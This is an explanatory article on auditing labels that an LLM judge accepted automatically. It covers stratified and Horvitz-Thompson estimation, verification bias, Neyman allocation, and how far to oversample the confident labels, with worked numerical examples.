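# Stratified and confidence-weighted audits of automatically accepted labels

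## Accepted labels, audit samples and weights

In a labelling audit, experts check a random sample of the labels that a machine approved on its own, to estimate how many of the labels outside the sample are wrong. The labels might mark comments as abusive or harmless, or a chatbot's answers as right or wrong. When there are too many for people to read, an organisation can have an automated judge, usually a large language model, check them first. The judge reads each item with its proposed label and returns a confidence between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the label is correct. Labels with confidence above a threshold go straight into the dataset, and people review the rest.

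An *accepted label* is one that the judge accepted and no person reviewed. Some accepted labels are wrong, and these are called *confident errors* when the judge accepted them with high confidence. The pipeline doesn't normally reveal confident errors, so the audit counts them, treating the expert's answer as the truth.

### Why the review queue cannot stand in for an audit

If a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 labels and passes the other 200 to human reviewers, who find 50 of them wrong, the review doesn't show how many of the 800 are wrong. The accepted labels could contain anywhere from 0 to 800 errors, and the reviewers would still have seen the same 200 labels. Applying the reviewed labels' 25% error rate to the accepted ones would probably overstate their errors, because the judge passed on the labels with low confidence. Correcting the 50 errors and reporting no others assumes that the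 accepted labels contain none.

The same gap makes the reviewed labels unsuitable for grading the judge. People confirmed only errors that the judge had flagged, so the judge seems to catch every error. Medical statisticians call this problem *verification bias*. It arises in studies of diagnostic tests because the patients who get a biopsy are mostly those with a suspicious result. Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, warned that leaving out unverified cases can seriously bias estimates of a test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They added that any correction requires an assumption about how cases were selected for verification.

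Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan looks normal in the other 400, and 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent all 400. Scaling both groups up to their full size gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, which lowers the estimated sensitivity to 67 out of 117, or 57%.

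That scaling-up is the Begg and Greenes correction, and weighted audits use the same method. It can fail in a clinic, because a doctor may order a biopsy after a normal scan based on something else about the patient, and then the 40 no longer resemble the other 360. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a review in BMJ Open, explains that disease rates within each result group stay unbiased if referral depends on the test result alone, but not if it depends on other information about the patient. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing accepted labels at random, but picking labels because they look odd reintroduces it.

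### From a sample to the error rate

Let $N$ be the number of accepted labels, and let $y_i$ be 1 if label $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The audit is after the error rate of the accepted labels,

$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

Before drawing anything, the auditor sorts the accepted labels into *strata*, groups that do not overlap and that together cover every label. Bands of judge confidence can serve as strata, and so can task types. Stratum $h$ holds $N_h$ labels, a share $W_h = N_h/N$ of the total, with an error rate of $p_h$. The auditor draws $n_h$ labels at random from it and finds a share $\hat p_h$ of them wrong. The stratified estimator puts the strata back together in their true sizes:

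$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h .$$

A second recipe works label by label. The *inclusion probability* $\pi_i$ is the chance, which the sampling design fixes in advance, that label $i$ enters the audit. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each audited value by this chance:

$$\hat p_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{audit}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i} .$$

A label with one chance in fifty of entering the audit counts fifty times, once for itself and 49 times for labels that nobody examined. The formula is named after Horvitz and Thompson (1952), who generalized the technique in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* to any sample drawn without replacement with unequal selection probabilities. It needs no strata, so it also covers designs that give each item its own probability, as the image-sharing platform Pinterest does in its daily estimate of policy-violating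 views. Horvitz and Thompson also discussed two schemes for how best to choose the probabilities, but conceded that both had limited application.

The two estimators are the same thing when the auditor samples at random within strata. Every label in stratum $h$ then has $\pi_i = n_h/N_h$, so its weight is $N_h/n_h$, and

$$\hat p_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{audit of } h} y_i = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h .$$

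The proof that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals $p$ on average over all the samples that the design could produce, takes two lines. Let $\delta_i$ be 1 if label $i$ enters the audit and 0 if not, so that the average value of $\delta_i$ is $\pi_i$. Then

$$\hat p_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i\,y_i}{\pi_i},$$

$$E(\hat p_{HT}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_i\,y_i}{\pi_i} = p .$$

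These lines do not involve the judge's confidence. Each label is already either right or wrong, and only the draw of the audit sample is random.

An example with ten labels shows this. Suppose the judge accepted six labels with a confidence of 0.96 and four with a confidence of 0.85. One of the six and two of the four are wrong, so the true error rate is 30%. The auditor doesn't know which labels are wrong and draws two at random from each group. Each label in the group of six has an inclusion probability of 2/6 and a weight of 3, while each label in the group of four has an inclusion probability of 2/4 and a weight of 2. There are 15 ways to draw two labels from six and 6 ways to draw two from four, so there are 90 equally likely audits.

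| Wrong labels found among the confident two | Wrong labels found among the other two | Number of the 90 audits | Raw share wrong | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 25% | 20% |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 25% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 75% | 70% |

The weighted estimates average exactly 30% over the 90 audits, so the procedure is unbiased. The raw shares average 33.3% because the design drew more heavily on the group with more errors and the raw share doesn't correct for that. The weighted estimate from any one audit can still be far from 30%. Only 5 of the 90 audits give exactly 30%, and 10 have no errors in their samples.

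The proof divides by $\pi_i$, so every accepted label needs a known, nonzero probability of being audited. A rule that exempts labels above some confidence from audit violates this requirement. If the auditor in the example checked all four of the less confident labels and none of the other six, the estimator could count only the two errors among those four. It would return 20% every time, with no sign that anything was missing. If a probability is unknown, the auditor can't calculate the correct weight. This happens, for example, when a reviewer skips long items or an engineer deletes some of the records between acceptance and the draw.

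Random selection also lets an auditor draw conclusions about the unchecked labels from a few checks. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, distinguish what an audit proves from what it supports by probability. In the most common outcome in the table, the auditor has checked four of the ten labels and found one wrong. These checks alone are compatible with any error rate from 10%, if the other six labels are all right, to 70%, if all six are wrong. Any narrower range depends on the checked labels having been chosen at random.

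### How far off an audit can be

When the auditor samples the strata independently, the variance of the stratified estimator is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad S_h^2 = \frac{N_h}{N_h-1}\,p_h(1-p_h).$$

Each stratum contributes to the variance of the estimate in proportion to the square of its share and to $S_h^2$, the variance of correctness within the stratum. This contribution shrinks as the auditor checks more labels, and the factor in brackets makes it zero when the auditor has checked the whole stratum. For the ten labels, the variance of the estimate is 0.033, and the standard error, its square root, is about 18 percentage points.

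Heavy weights are especially risky when errors are rare. In the scan example, each cancer found in a patient with a normal scan stands for ten patients, so a single biopsy result can change the estimate substantially. Cronin and Vickers show that with two such cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, with one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. They also cite a published study of a self-sampling test for cervical cancer, in which 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case among those examined would have lowered that to 70%.

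In their simulation, the corrected estimate had little bias but was imprecise. They generated 5,000 patients, a tenth of them with the disease, and verified about 10% of the patients. The chance of verification rose from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of test results to 34% in the highest. They estimated the area under the curve, which is the probability that the test ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, and its true value was 0.750. Over 2,000 repetitions the corrected estimate averaged 0.758, but the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Confidence intervals from an audit of accepted labels can also miss the true value too often. When the audit finds no errors in a large stratum, $\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)$ is zero, so the estimated variance of that stratum is also zero and the usual interval is too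 narrow.

Checking more patients overall did not fix this, because a near-zero probability of being checked does much the same harm as a probability of zero. In another run, they verified 60% of the patients but almost nobody in the lowest three tenths. The average fell to 0.728, and the intervals covered the true value 67% of the time.

### What confidence is for

A judge is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches the share of its labels that are correct, so that nine in ten labels accepted at 0.9 confidence are right. A common measure of this is the expected calibration error, which groups outputs into bands by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of outputs.

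Current models are still poorly calibrated. Choi and colleagues asked eight models for answers and confidences on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with images, and all eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's average stated confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.108, and the widest gap among the eight was 59.6 points. These models were rating their own answers, which is slightly different from judging someone else's labels. Still, averaging stated confidence is clearly not a valid way to measure accuracy. In the ten-label example, the average confidence of 0.916 implies that about 8% of the labels are wrong, but 30% are.

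The weighted audit still worked in that example because it used the confidence values 0.96 and 0.85 only to sort the labels into two strata. The judge could have written "green" and "blue" instead, and the audit would have worked as well. Choi and colleagues make the general point that validity comes from random sampling within each stratum and from the population weights, and that confidence helps only if it separates outputs with different error rates.

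If the judge's confidence fails to separate right labels from wrong ones, the estimate becomes less precise. Suppose confidence were nearly worthless, with two wrong labels among the six confident ones and one among the other four. Estimates from auditing two labels in each pile would still average 30%, but the standard error would rise from 18.3 to 20.5 points, compared with 18.7 for a plain random draw of four labels from the ten. Poor calibration can therefore widen the interval, but it cannot bias the estimate as long as the auditor follows the design's sampling probabilities.

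### Dividing the audits among the strata

The estimator is valid however the audits are divided among the strata, as long as each stratum gets at least one. Arthur Bowley, who pioneered sampling in British social surveys, had considered only samples in which each stratum's share matched its share of the population. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, dropped this restriction. He showed that the estimate stays sound "whatever the properties of single strata" if the sample contains units from every one, and then asked which sample sizes make the variance smallest.

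The answer follows from a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimising something under a constraint. In the variance formula only the sum of $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h$ depends on the sample sizes. With a budget of $n$ audits the problem is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h} + \lambda\Big(\sum_h n_h - n\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $n_h$ to zero gives $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2 = \lambda$, so $n_h$ is proportional to $W_hS_h$. Because the audits must add up to $n$,

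$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_k W_kS_k} .$$

This is *Neyman allocation*. The left side of the condition, $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$, is the drop in variance from one more audit in stratum $h$. At the optimum it is the same in every stratum, because otherwise moving an audit from one stratum to another would lower the variance. Neyman derived the rule algebraically. He split the variance into three terms, only one of which depends on how the audits are divided. That term is a sum of squares that is zero exactly when the sizes follow the rule, so any departure from the rule raises the variance.

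Audits may differ in cost. A specialist's reading of a medical label takes longer than a glance at a spam label. If an audit in stratum $h$ costs $c_h$ and the total budget is $C$, the constraint becomes $\sum_h c_hn_h = C$, the condition becomes $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2 = \lambda c_h$, and

$$n_h = C\,\frac{W_hS_h/\sqrt{c_h}}{\sum_k W_kS_k\sqrt{c_k}} .$$

Other things equal, the number of audits in a stratum is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per audit, so a stratum whose audits cost four times as much gets half as many audits. Choi and colleagues arrive at the same square-root rule for dividing a budget between human labels and calls to an automated judge.

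For a binary outcome such as an error, $S_h$ is very nearly $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. It is largest when half the labels are wrong and falls towards zero as the error rate does. At an error rate of 10% it is 0.30, at 1% it is 0.10 and at 0.1% it is 0.03. Under Neyman allocation the number of audits per label is proportional to $S_h$, so a stratum with 1% errors gets about a third as many audits per label as a stratum with 10%.

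Two simpler rules compete with it. *Proportional allocation* gives each stratum audits in proportion to its size, and *equal allocation* gives every stratum the same number. Here is how the three would divide 110 audits between 5,000 confident labels, 1% of them wrong, and 500 less confident ones, 8% of them wrong:

| Rule | Audits of the 5,000 | Audits of the 500 | What the auditor must know |
|---|---|---|---|
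| Proportional | 100 | 10 | The size of each stratum |
| Equal | 55 | 55 | The number of strata |
| Neyman | 86 | 24 | The size and error rate of each stratum |

Proportional allocation is a low-risk choice. It gives all audited labels equal weight, so the raw share of errors in the audit is already the right estimate. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) restates the standard result that, for large strata, the variance under Neyman allocation is at most that under proportional allocation, which is at most that of a simple random sample. Choi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the error rates are, to bound the chance that the estimate misses the truth by more than a chosen margin. Among stratified designs, proportional allocation makes this bound tightest. With this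 bound, guaranteeing an estimate within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability takes 738 audits, compared with about 73 under the ordinary normal approximation if 5% of the labels are wrong.

Equal allocation suits an auditor who wants a separate estimate for each stratum. It is often a poor choice for estimating the overall rate, because judges tend to give most of their accepted labels nearly the same high confidence. Choi and colleagues note that equal allocation then draws most of the sample from confidence bands with few labels, and too little from the band that contains most of the labels.

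Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to find. In practice the auditor uses the rates they expect, which is most dangerous for the confident stratum, where the expected rate is lowest. If an auditor expects 0.1% of the confident labels to be wrong and the truth is 5%, the formula uses about a seventh of the stratum's real standard deviation. An expected rate of zero gives the stratum no audits at all, which breaks the condition for an unbiased estimate. Neyman, who was surveying Polish workers, imagined one stratum in which 60% of the people were workers and another in which 5% were. He generally advised against omitting the second, because a large stratum with a low rate can hold as many workers as a small one with a high rate, and the circumstances of workers in the two strata may differ. Similarly, in the table above, the 5,000 confident labels contain 50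 errors and the 500 others contain 40.

Fogliato and colleagues tested Neyman allocation by estimating the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a range of image-classification tasks. They computed each stratum's standard deviation from the models' confidence scores. On the Pascal VOC 2007 images, scores near 1 implied that correctness varied little, so Neyman allocation gave that stratum too few labels, although correctness there varied considerably. On the Stanford Cars images, the model made few errors where its scores were high, and Neyman allocation performed considerably better than proportional allocation. Across the tasks, Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling, but it consistently matched or beat it when the scores came from a stronger model and the researchers had first calibrated them on labelled data.

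Calibration matters to an audit when deciding how many labels to check in each stratum. An auditor with no such labelled data can follow Neyman's advice for surveys whose variances can't be guessed beforehand, and sample each stratum in proportion to its size. Another option is to audit more labels in the confident stratum than its believed error rate would justify, and accept some loss of precision if that belief is right.

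## A pipeline with 100,000 accepted labels: what it costs to audit the confident ones more

This section uses a hypothetical example with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to check. A judge has accepted 100,000 labels, and the budget covers 1,000 audits. The auditor sorts the labels into three strata by the judge's confidence.

| Stratum | Labels | Error rate | Wrong labels | Standard deviation $S_h$ |
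|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 80,000 | 0.5% | 400 | 0.071 |
| Middle | 15,000 | 4% | 600 | 0.196 |
| Least confident | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 0.400 |
| All accepted labels | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 0.140 |

Half of the errors are in the smallest stratum, but the confident stratum is so large that it still holds a fifth of them. The auditor knows the sizes of the strata but not their error rates.

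Error rates fall with confidence like this in real data too. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) sorted a public collection of online comments into fifths by a text classifier's confidence. The classifier was wrong on 31.2% of the least confident fifth and 2.1% of the most confident.

The figures below leave out the finite population correction, the factor $1-n_h/N_h$ in the variance formula. Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977), a standard textbook, allows this when the sample is a negligible part of each stratum. For stratified designs, the correction subtracts the same amount from the variance however the auditor divides the audits among the strata, so it can't change how those designs rank. Here it would lower the smallest variance by 1.6%.

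### Four ways to spend 1,000 audits

If the auditor draws 1,000 labels at random from all 100,000, the variance is $0.02\times0.98/1{,}000$, and the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1% to 2.9%.

For Neyman allocation, the auditor multiplies each stratum's share by its standard deviation:

$$0.80\times0.0705 = 0.0564,\qquad 0.15\times0.196 = 0.0294,\qquad 0.05\times0.400 = 0.0200 .$$

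These add up to 0.1058, so the strata get 53.3%, 27.8% and 18.9% of the audits. The standard error is $0.1058/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or 0.33 points.

The *effective sample size* expresses such differences as numbers of audits. It is the size of a simple random sample that would give the same precision.

| Design | Confident | Middle | Least confident | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
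| Simple random | about 800 | about 150 | about 50 | 0.44 | 1,000 |
| Proportional | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.42 | 1,105 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.37 | 1,469 |
| Neyman | 533 | 278 | 189 | 0.33 | 1,750 |

Proportional allocation gains little because it only fixes the number of audits in each stratum at the average for a random draw. If the auditor knew the error rates, Neyman allocation would do as well as a random draw of 1,750 labels, saving 750 expert reviews.

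Equal allocation beats proportional allocation here, although it can do badly when most labels fall in one confidence band. Cochran gives a similar example, in which he estimates the total population of 64 American cities in 1930 from a sample of 24. He puts the 16 largest cities in one stratum and the other 48 in a second. His standard error is 2.37 million people for a simple random sample, 1.37 million for proportional allocation and 1.04 million for 12 cities from each stratum. The variance among the large cities is nearly ten times that among the others. Neyman allocation for his figures would sample 12.2 large cities and 11.8 others, so equal allocation is nearly optimal. In the pipeline, equal allocation is also closer to the optimum than proportional allocation is, but only because the confident stratum has few errors. If 2% of the confident labels were wrong instead of 0.5%, equal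 allocation would have a standard error of 0.64 points, compared with 0.56 for a simple random sample.

### What 533 audits of confident labels find

Neyman allocation gives the confident stratum more audits than the other two combined. But it also gives that stratum the lowest audit rate, at one in 150 labels, compared with one in 54 in the middle stratum and one in 26 in the least confident. So a claim that a design "concentrates on the confident labels" could be true of the number of audits but false of the rate.

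At an error rate of 0.5%, the 533 audits find 2.7 errors on average, and the chance that they find none is $0.995^{533}$, or about 7%. The 189 audits of the least confident stratum find about 38 errors. About 5.2% of all the audited labels are wrong, so an auditor who forgot to apply the weights would report more than twice the true error rate.

Each error found among the confident labels counts for 150 labels. A single extra error therefore adds 0.15 points to the estimate, nearly half the standard error. With fewer audits the weight grows, and so does the chance of finding nothing:

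| Audits of the confident stratum | Labels that each error stands for | Average number of errors found | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 266 | 301 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 333 | 240 | 1.7 | 19% |
| 533 | 150 | 2.7 | 7% |
| 650 | 123 | 3.3 | 4% |
| 800 | 100 | 4.0 | 2% |
| 900 | 89 | 4.5 | 1% |

Finding no errors in the confident stratum does the most damage, because it lowers both the estimated error rate and its estimated standard error. Suppose an auditor using Neyman allocation finds no errors among the 533 confident labels audited, and errors at the usual rate in the other strata. The estimated error rate is then 1.6% instead of 2%, because it misses the 400 errors among the confident labels. The estimated standard error is 0.23 points instead of 0.33, because the confident stratum appears to have no variation.

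If 0.56% of the confident labels were wrong, an audit of 533 would still find no errors 5% of the time. Finding none therefore puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on the stratum's error rate at 0.56%, or about 450 wrong labels. Reporting this limit next to the zero avoids giving the impression that the stratum is free of errors.

### Oversampling against two benchmarks

*Oversampling* a stratum means giving it more audits than a benchmark would, so whether a stratum is oversampled depends on the benchmark. In this pipeline, proportional allocation gives the confident stratum 800 audits and Neyman allocation gives it 533. An auditor who checks 650 confident labels is oversampling relative to Neyman allocation but undersampling relative to proportional allocation. Checking 900 would be oversampling relative to both, and checking 333 would not be oversampling relative to either.

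Neyman allocation is the benchmark for the rest of this section unless the text says otherwise, because comparing a design with it shows how much precision is lost by auditing some labels more closely. Comparing the design with proportional allocation shows which labels those are.

### The price of leaving the optimum

An auditor who plans to depart from Neyman allocation can use the variance formula to derive, in a few lines, how much the variance will rise.

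Write $a_h = W_hS_h$ for each stratum and $A$ for the sum of these values. Without the finite population correction, the variance for any division $n_h$ is

$$V = \sum_h \frac{a_h^2}{n_h} .$$

Neyman allocation uses $n_h^* = n\,a_h/A$. Putting that into the formula gives the smallest possible variance, $V_{\min} = A^2/n$. Since $a_h = A\,n_h^*/n$, the variance of any other division is

$$V = \frac{A^2}{n^2}\sum_h\frac{(n_h^*)^2}{n_h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{V}{V_{\min}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h\frac{(n_h^*)^2}{n_h} .$$

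Both divisions use the same $n$ audits. Expanding the square therefore gives

$$\sum_h\frac{(n_h-n_h^*)^2}{n_h} = n - 2n + \sum_h\frac{(n_h^*)^2}{n_h} .$$

Dividing by $n$ and comparing the two results gives the excess-variance formula:

$$\frac{V-V_{\min}}{V_{\min}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h\frac{(n_h-n_h^*)^2}{n_h} .$$

The relative increase depends on the squares of the departures, so small departures add very little to it. Each square is divided by the number of audits the stratum gets, so taking audits away from a small stratum adds more to the increase than giving the same number to a large one.

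Suppose the auditor raises the confident stratum from 533 to 650 audits and cuts the other two to 210 and 140. The three terms of the sum are then about 21, 22 and 17, which total 60. Dividing by 1,000 gives a 6% increase in variance. The standard error rises from 0.335 to 0.345 points, a difference few readers would notice in a published estimate.

With 900 audits in the confident stratum, 60 in the middle one and 40 in the least confident, the terms are about 150, 790 and 555. The variance is 2.5 times the minimum, and the standard error is 0.53 points, worse than the 0.44 of a simple random sample. These 1,000 audits are about as informative as 702 random ones. Nearly all of the loss of precision comes from the two strata that got fewer audits. Morikawa and colleagues give the exact drop in variance from one more audit, which in this notation is $a_h^2/[n_h(n_h+1)]$. At 900/60/40, one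 more audit of the least confident stratum would lower the variance 62 times as much as one more audit of the confident stratum.

Survey statisticians have also used the flatness near the optimum to keep weights from becoming too unequal while retaining some of the precision of Neyman allocation. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, an article in *Survey Methodology*, studies designs partway between proportional and Neyman allocation for this purpose. It proves that a flat region exists near the optimum and reports uses of the method at INSEE, the French statistics office. It also finds that the customary half-and-half mixture is not always the most effective.

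In the pipeline, mixing Neyman allocation with proportional allocation moves audits towards the confident stratum, because proportional allocation gives that stratum more audits. Moving a quarter of the way from Neyman to proportional allocation raises the variance by 2%, moving halfway raises it by 9%, and moving all the way raises it by 58%. The halfway mixture assigns 667, 214 and 119 audits to the three strata, close to the 650/210/140 design. It also brings the weights closer together, from 150, 54 and 26 labels per audit under Neyman allocation to about 120, 70 and 42.

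### When the judge misleads the planner

So far the auditor has planned with the correct error rates. An auditor who doesn't know them has to estimate them, most obviously from the judge's own confidence.

Suppose the judge's average stated confidence in that stratum is 0.9995. The planner takes this at face value and expects 0.05% of the labels to be wrong, but 2% actually are. The other two strata are as before. The confident stratum contains 1,600 wrong labels instead of the expected 40, and the overall error rate is 3.2%.

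If the planner trusts the judge's confidence when allocating the 1,000 audits, the confident stratum gets 266, the middle one 437 and the least confident one 297. This design has a standard error of 0.71 points, compared with 0.56 for a simple random sample. Each error found among the 266 confident labels represents about 300 labels, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 0.3 points.

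The 650/210/140 design has a standard error of 0.51 points in the same situation. Neyman allocation with the true rates would be 694/182/124, and its standard error would also round to 0.51. The design's variance is less than 1% higher than Neyman allocation's when 2% of the confident stratum is wrong, compared with 6% higher when 0.5% is wrong.

Here are the standard errors, in percentage points, for three possible error rates in the confident stratum:

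| Design | 0.05% wrong | 0.5% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 266/437/297 (Neyman for 0.05%) | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 333 each (equal) | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 533/278/189 (Neyman for 0.5%) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 650/210/140 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 800/150/50 (proportional) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 900/60/40 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Simple random | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The table shows how moderate oversampling protects against planning for the wrong rate. The standard error of the 650/210/140 design changes less than that of the design planned for 0.05%, and it is never far from the best available. But its variance is 6% higher than that of the design a planner would choose who rightly expects 0.5%. If the planner rightly expects 0.05%, the increase is 65%, because nearly all of the extra audits go to labels that are almost certain to be right.

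Whether to audit 650/210/140 labels instead of 266/437/297 depends on how much the planner trusts the judge. If 0.05% of the confident stratum is wrong, the 650/210/140 allocation adds about 3 millionths to the expected squared error, which equals the variance because the estimate is unbiased. If 2% is wrong, it reduces that error by about 24 millionths. With only these two possibilities, 650/210/140 has the lower expected squared error when the planner gives the 2% case a probability above about 11%. Few auditors could confidently put the probability below that before an expert had checked any of the accepted labels.

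A planner who is this wrong will discover the mistake, because the 266 audits would find on average 5.3 errors rather than the 0.13 implied by the judge's confidence. The estimate is still unbiased, and its interval is wide enough to reflect its imprecision. But the organisation has spent its budget and may need a second audit.

A smaller misjudgement is harder to detect. Suppose the planner uses the same 266 audits of the confident stratum, and the true error rate there is 0.5%, ten times the expected rate. In 26% of audits, the auditor finds no confident errors and has no reason to doubt the judge. If the other strata then give their usual results, the overall estimate is 1.6%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to just under 2.0%, which excludes the true overall rate of 2%. With 650 audits of the confident stratum, the auditor finds no confident errors only 4% of the time.

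A small pilot sample can mislead a planner as badly as the judge does. An auditor might first check a few labels from each stratum and use the variation among them to plan the rest of the audit. When errors are rare, the first few confident labels will probably all be right, so their estimated standard deviation will be zero. Morikawa and colleagues tested rules of this kind on the online comments, with 500 simulated audits for each budget. One rule always took the next label from the stratum where it would reduce the variance most, as estimated from the labels checked so far. With 2,000 labels, this rule's mean squared error was 33.6 times that of Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. For equal allocation, which uses no estimates, the ratio was 1.21.

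The failed rule put an average of 1,506 of its 2,000 labels into the least confident fifth, when the optimum was 703. Its squared error was 1.8 times the optimal error with a budget of 100 labels and 33.6 times with 2,000. One would expect this if the rule stops sampling a stratum after an unlucky start, because a larger budget then doesn't correct the mistake. Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum number of labels for every stratum in practice. Their slightly different reason is that a design based only on the average can leave too few labels in groups that matter for fairness or safety.

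### Basu's elephant

The designs above are all unbiased, including the bad ones, so unbiasedness alone does not make a design good. The best-known criticism of relying on it is in *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971), where a circus owner needs the total weight of his 50 elephants but can weigh only one. Records from three years ago show that Sambo, a middle-sized elephant, was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply the result by 50.

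The circus statistician objects that nobody can get an unbiased estimate by picking an elephant on purpose. They compromise on a random draw that gives Sambo a 99/100 chance and each of the other 49 elephants a 1/4,900 chance. The draw picks Sambo. The owner wants to multiply Sambo's weight by 50, but the statistician insists on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides it by 99/100. The estimate for the whole herd is therefore barely more than the weight of one elephant. The statistician loses his job when the owner asks what the estimate would have been if they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant, and he answers that it would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

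Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes and the herd weighs 200. In 99 draws out of 100 the estimate is 4.04 tonnes, and in the remaining draw it is 19,600. Over the 100 draws the estimates average exactly 200 tonnes, so the procedure is unbiased, but neither estimate is close enough to 200 for the owner to use.

An auditor can build the same thing from accepted labels. In the original pipeline, where 0.5% of the 80,000 confident labels are wrong, suppose the auditor checks only one of them and uses the other 999 audits on the other two strata. That one label has a weight of 80,000. The estimate is around 1.6% in the 99.5% of audits where the label is right, and about 82% in the 0.5% where it is wrong. The average is 2%, consistent with the proof, and the standard error is 5.6 points.

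The usual reply to Basu is that the probabilities were badly chosen. If every elephant had the same 1/50 chance, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would be 50 times the drawn elephant's weight, which is the owner's own formula. The old records allow an even better choice, which is to make each elephant's chance proportional to its weight three years ago. The estimate is then the herd's old total scaled by how much the drawn elephant has grown, and it is exactly right if all the elephants have grown by the same percentage. The estimator works well when the probabilities are roughly proportional to the values, but the compromise gave Sambo 4,851 times the chance of another elephant of the same size.

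Another fix is to divide by the sum of the sampling weights in the sample instead of the known number of elephants. Sambo's sampling weight then cancels, and the estimate is again 50 times the body weight of the drawn elephant, though it is somewhat biased if Sambo isn't average. This correction doesn't change the estimates from the stratified audits here, including the 82%, because with a fixed number of audits in each stratum, the sampling weights already add up to 100,000 in every sample.

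The reply defends the estimator, but part of Basu's objection remains. The estimate is right on average over all possible samples, but the organisation has only one sample. A design with 266 audits in a stratum of 80,000 is a mild case of the circus plan. It gives the largest weights to the labels that the planner thought least worth checking, so the estimate can be far off when some of them are wrong. An auditor can guard against this before drawing the sample by working out how far one error found in each stratum would move the estimate. In the confident stratum, one error would move it by 0.3 points with 266 audits and 0.12 points with 650.

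The owner's estimate, fifty times Sambo's weight, is good only if Sambo is still average, and weighing Sambo can't test that. Trusting the judge's confidence instead of auditing the confident stratum also relies on an untested assumption.

### How far to oversample

Neyman allocation would assign almost exactly 650 audits to the confident labels if 1.3% of them were wrong. Choosing 650 therefore means planning for a pessimistic error rate. An auditor can choose that rate first and calculate the number of audits from it, instead of guessing the number. The rate also limits how many audits the insurance argument can justify.

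Let $m$ be the number of audits of the confident stratum and $m^*$ the number under Neyman allocation. If the auditor divides the remaining audits between the other strata by Neyman's rule, the excess-variance formula reduces to

$$\frac{V-V_{\min}}{V_{\min}} = \frac{(m-m^*)^2}{m\,(n-m)} .$$

| Audits of the confident stratum | Extra variance if 0.5% wrong | Extra variance if 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
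| 533 | 0% | 10% |
| 600 | 2% | 4% |
| 650 | 6% | 1% |
| 700 | 13% | 0% |
| 800 | 44% | 7% |
| 900 | 149% | 47% |

An auditor who thinks the rate is between 0.5% and 2% can choose about 614 audits and lose less than 3% at either end. Beyond 694, the optimum for 2%, each further audit of the confident stratum makes the overall estimate worse whichever rate in that range is true. With about 846 or more, the design does worse than a simple random sample if 0.5% of the confident labels are wrong. No error rate could justify 900, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome is at most 0.5, and even then Neyman allocation gives the confident stratum only 890 audits.

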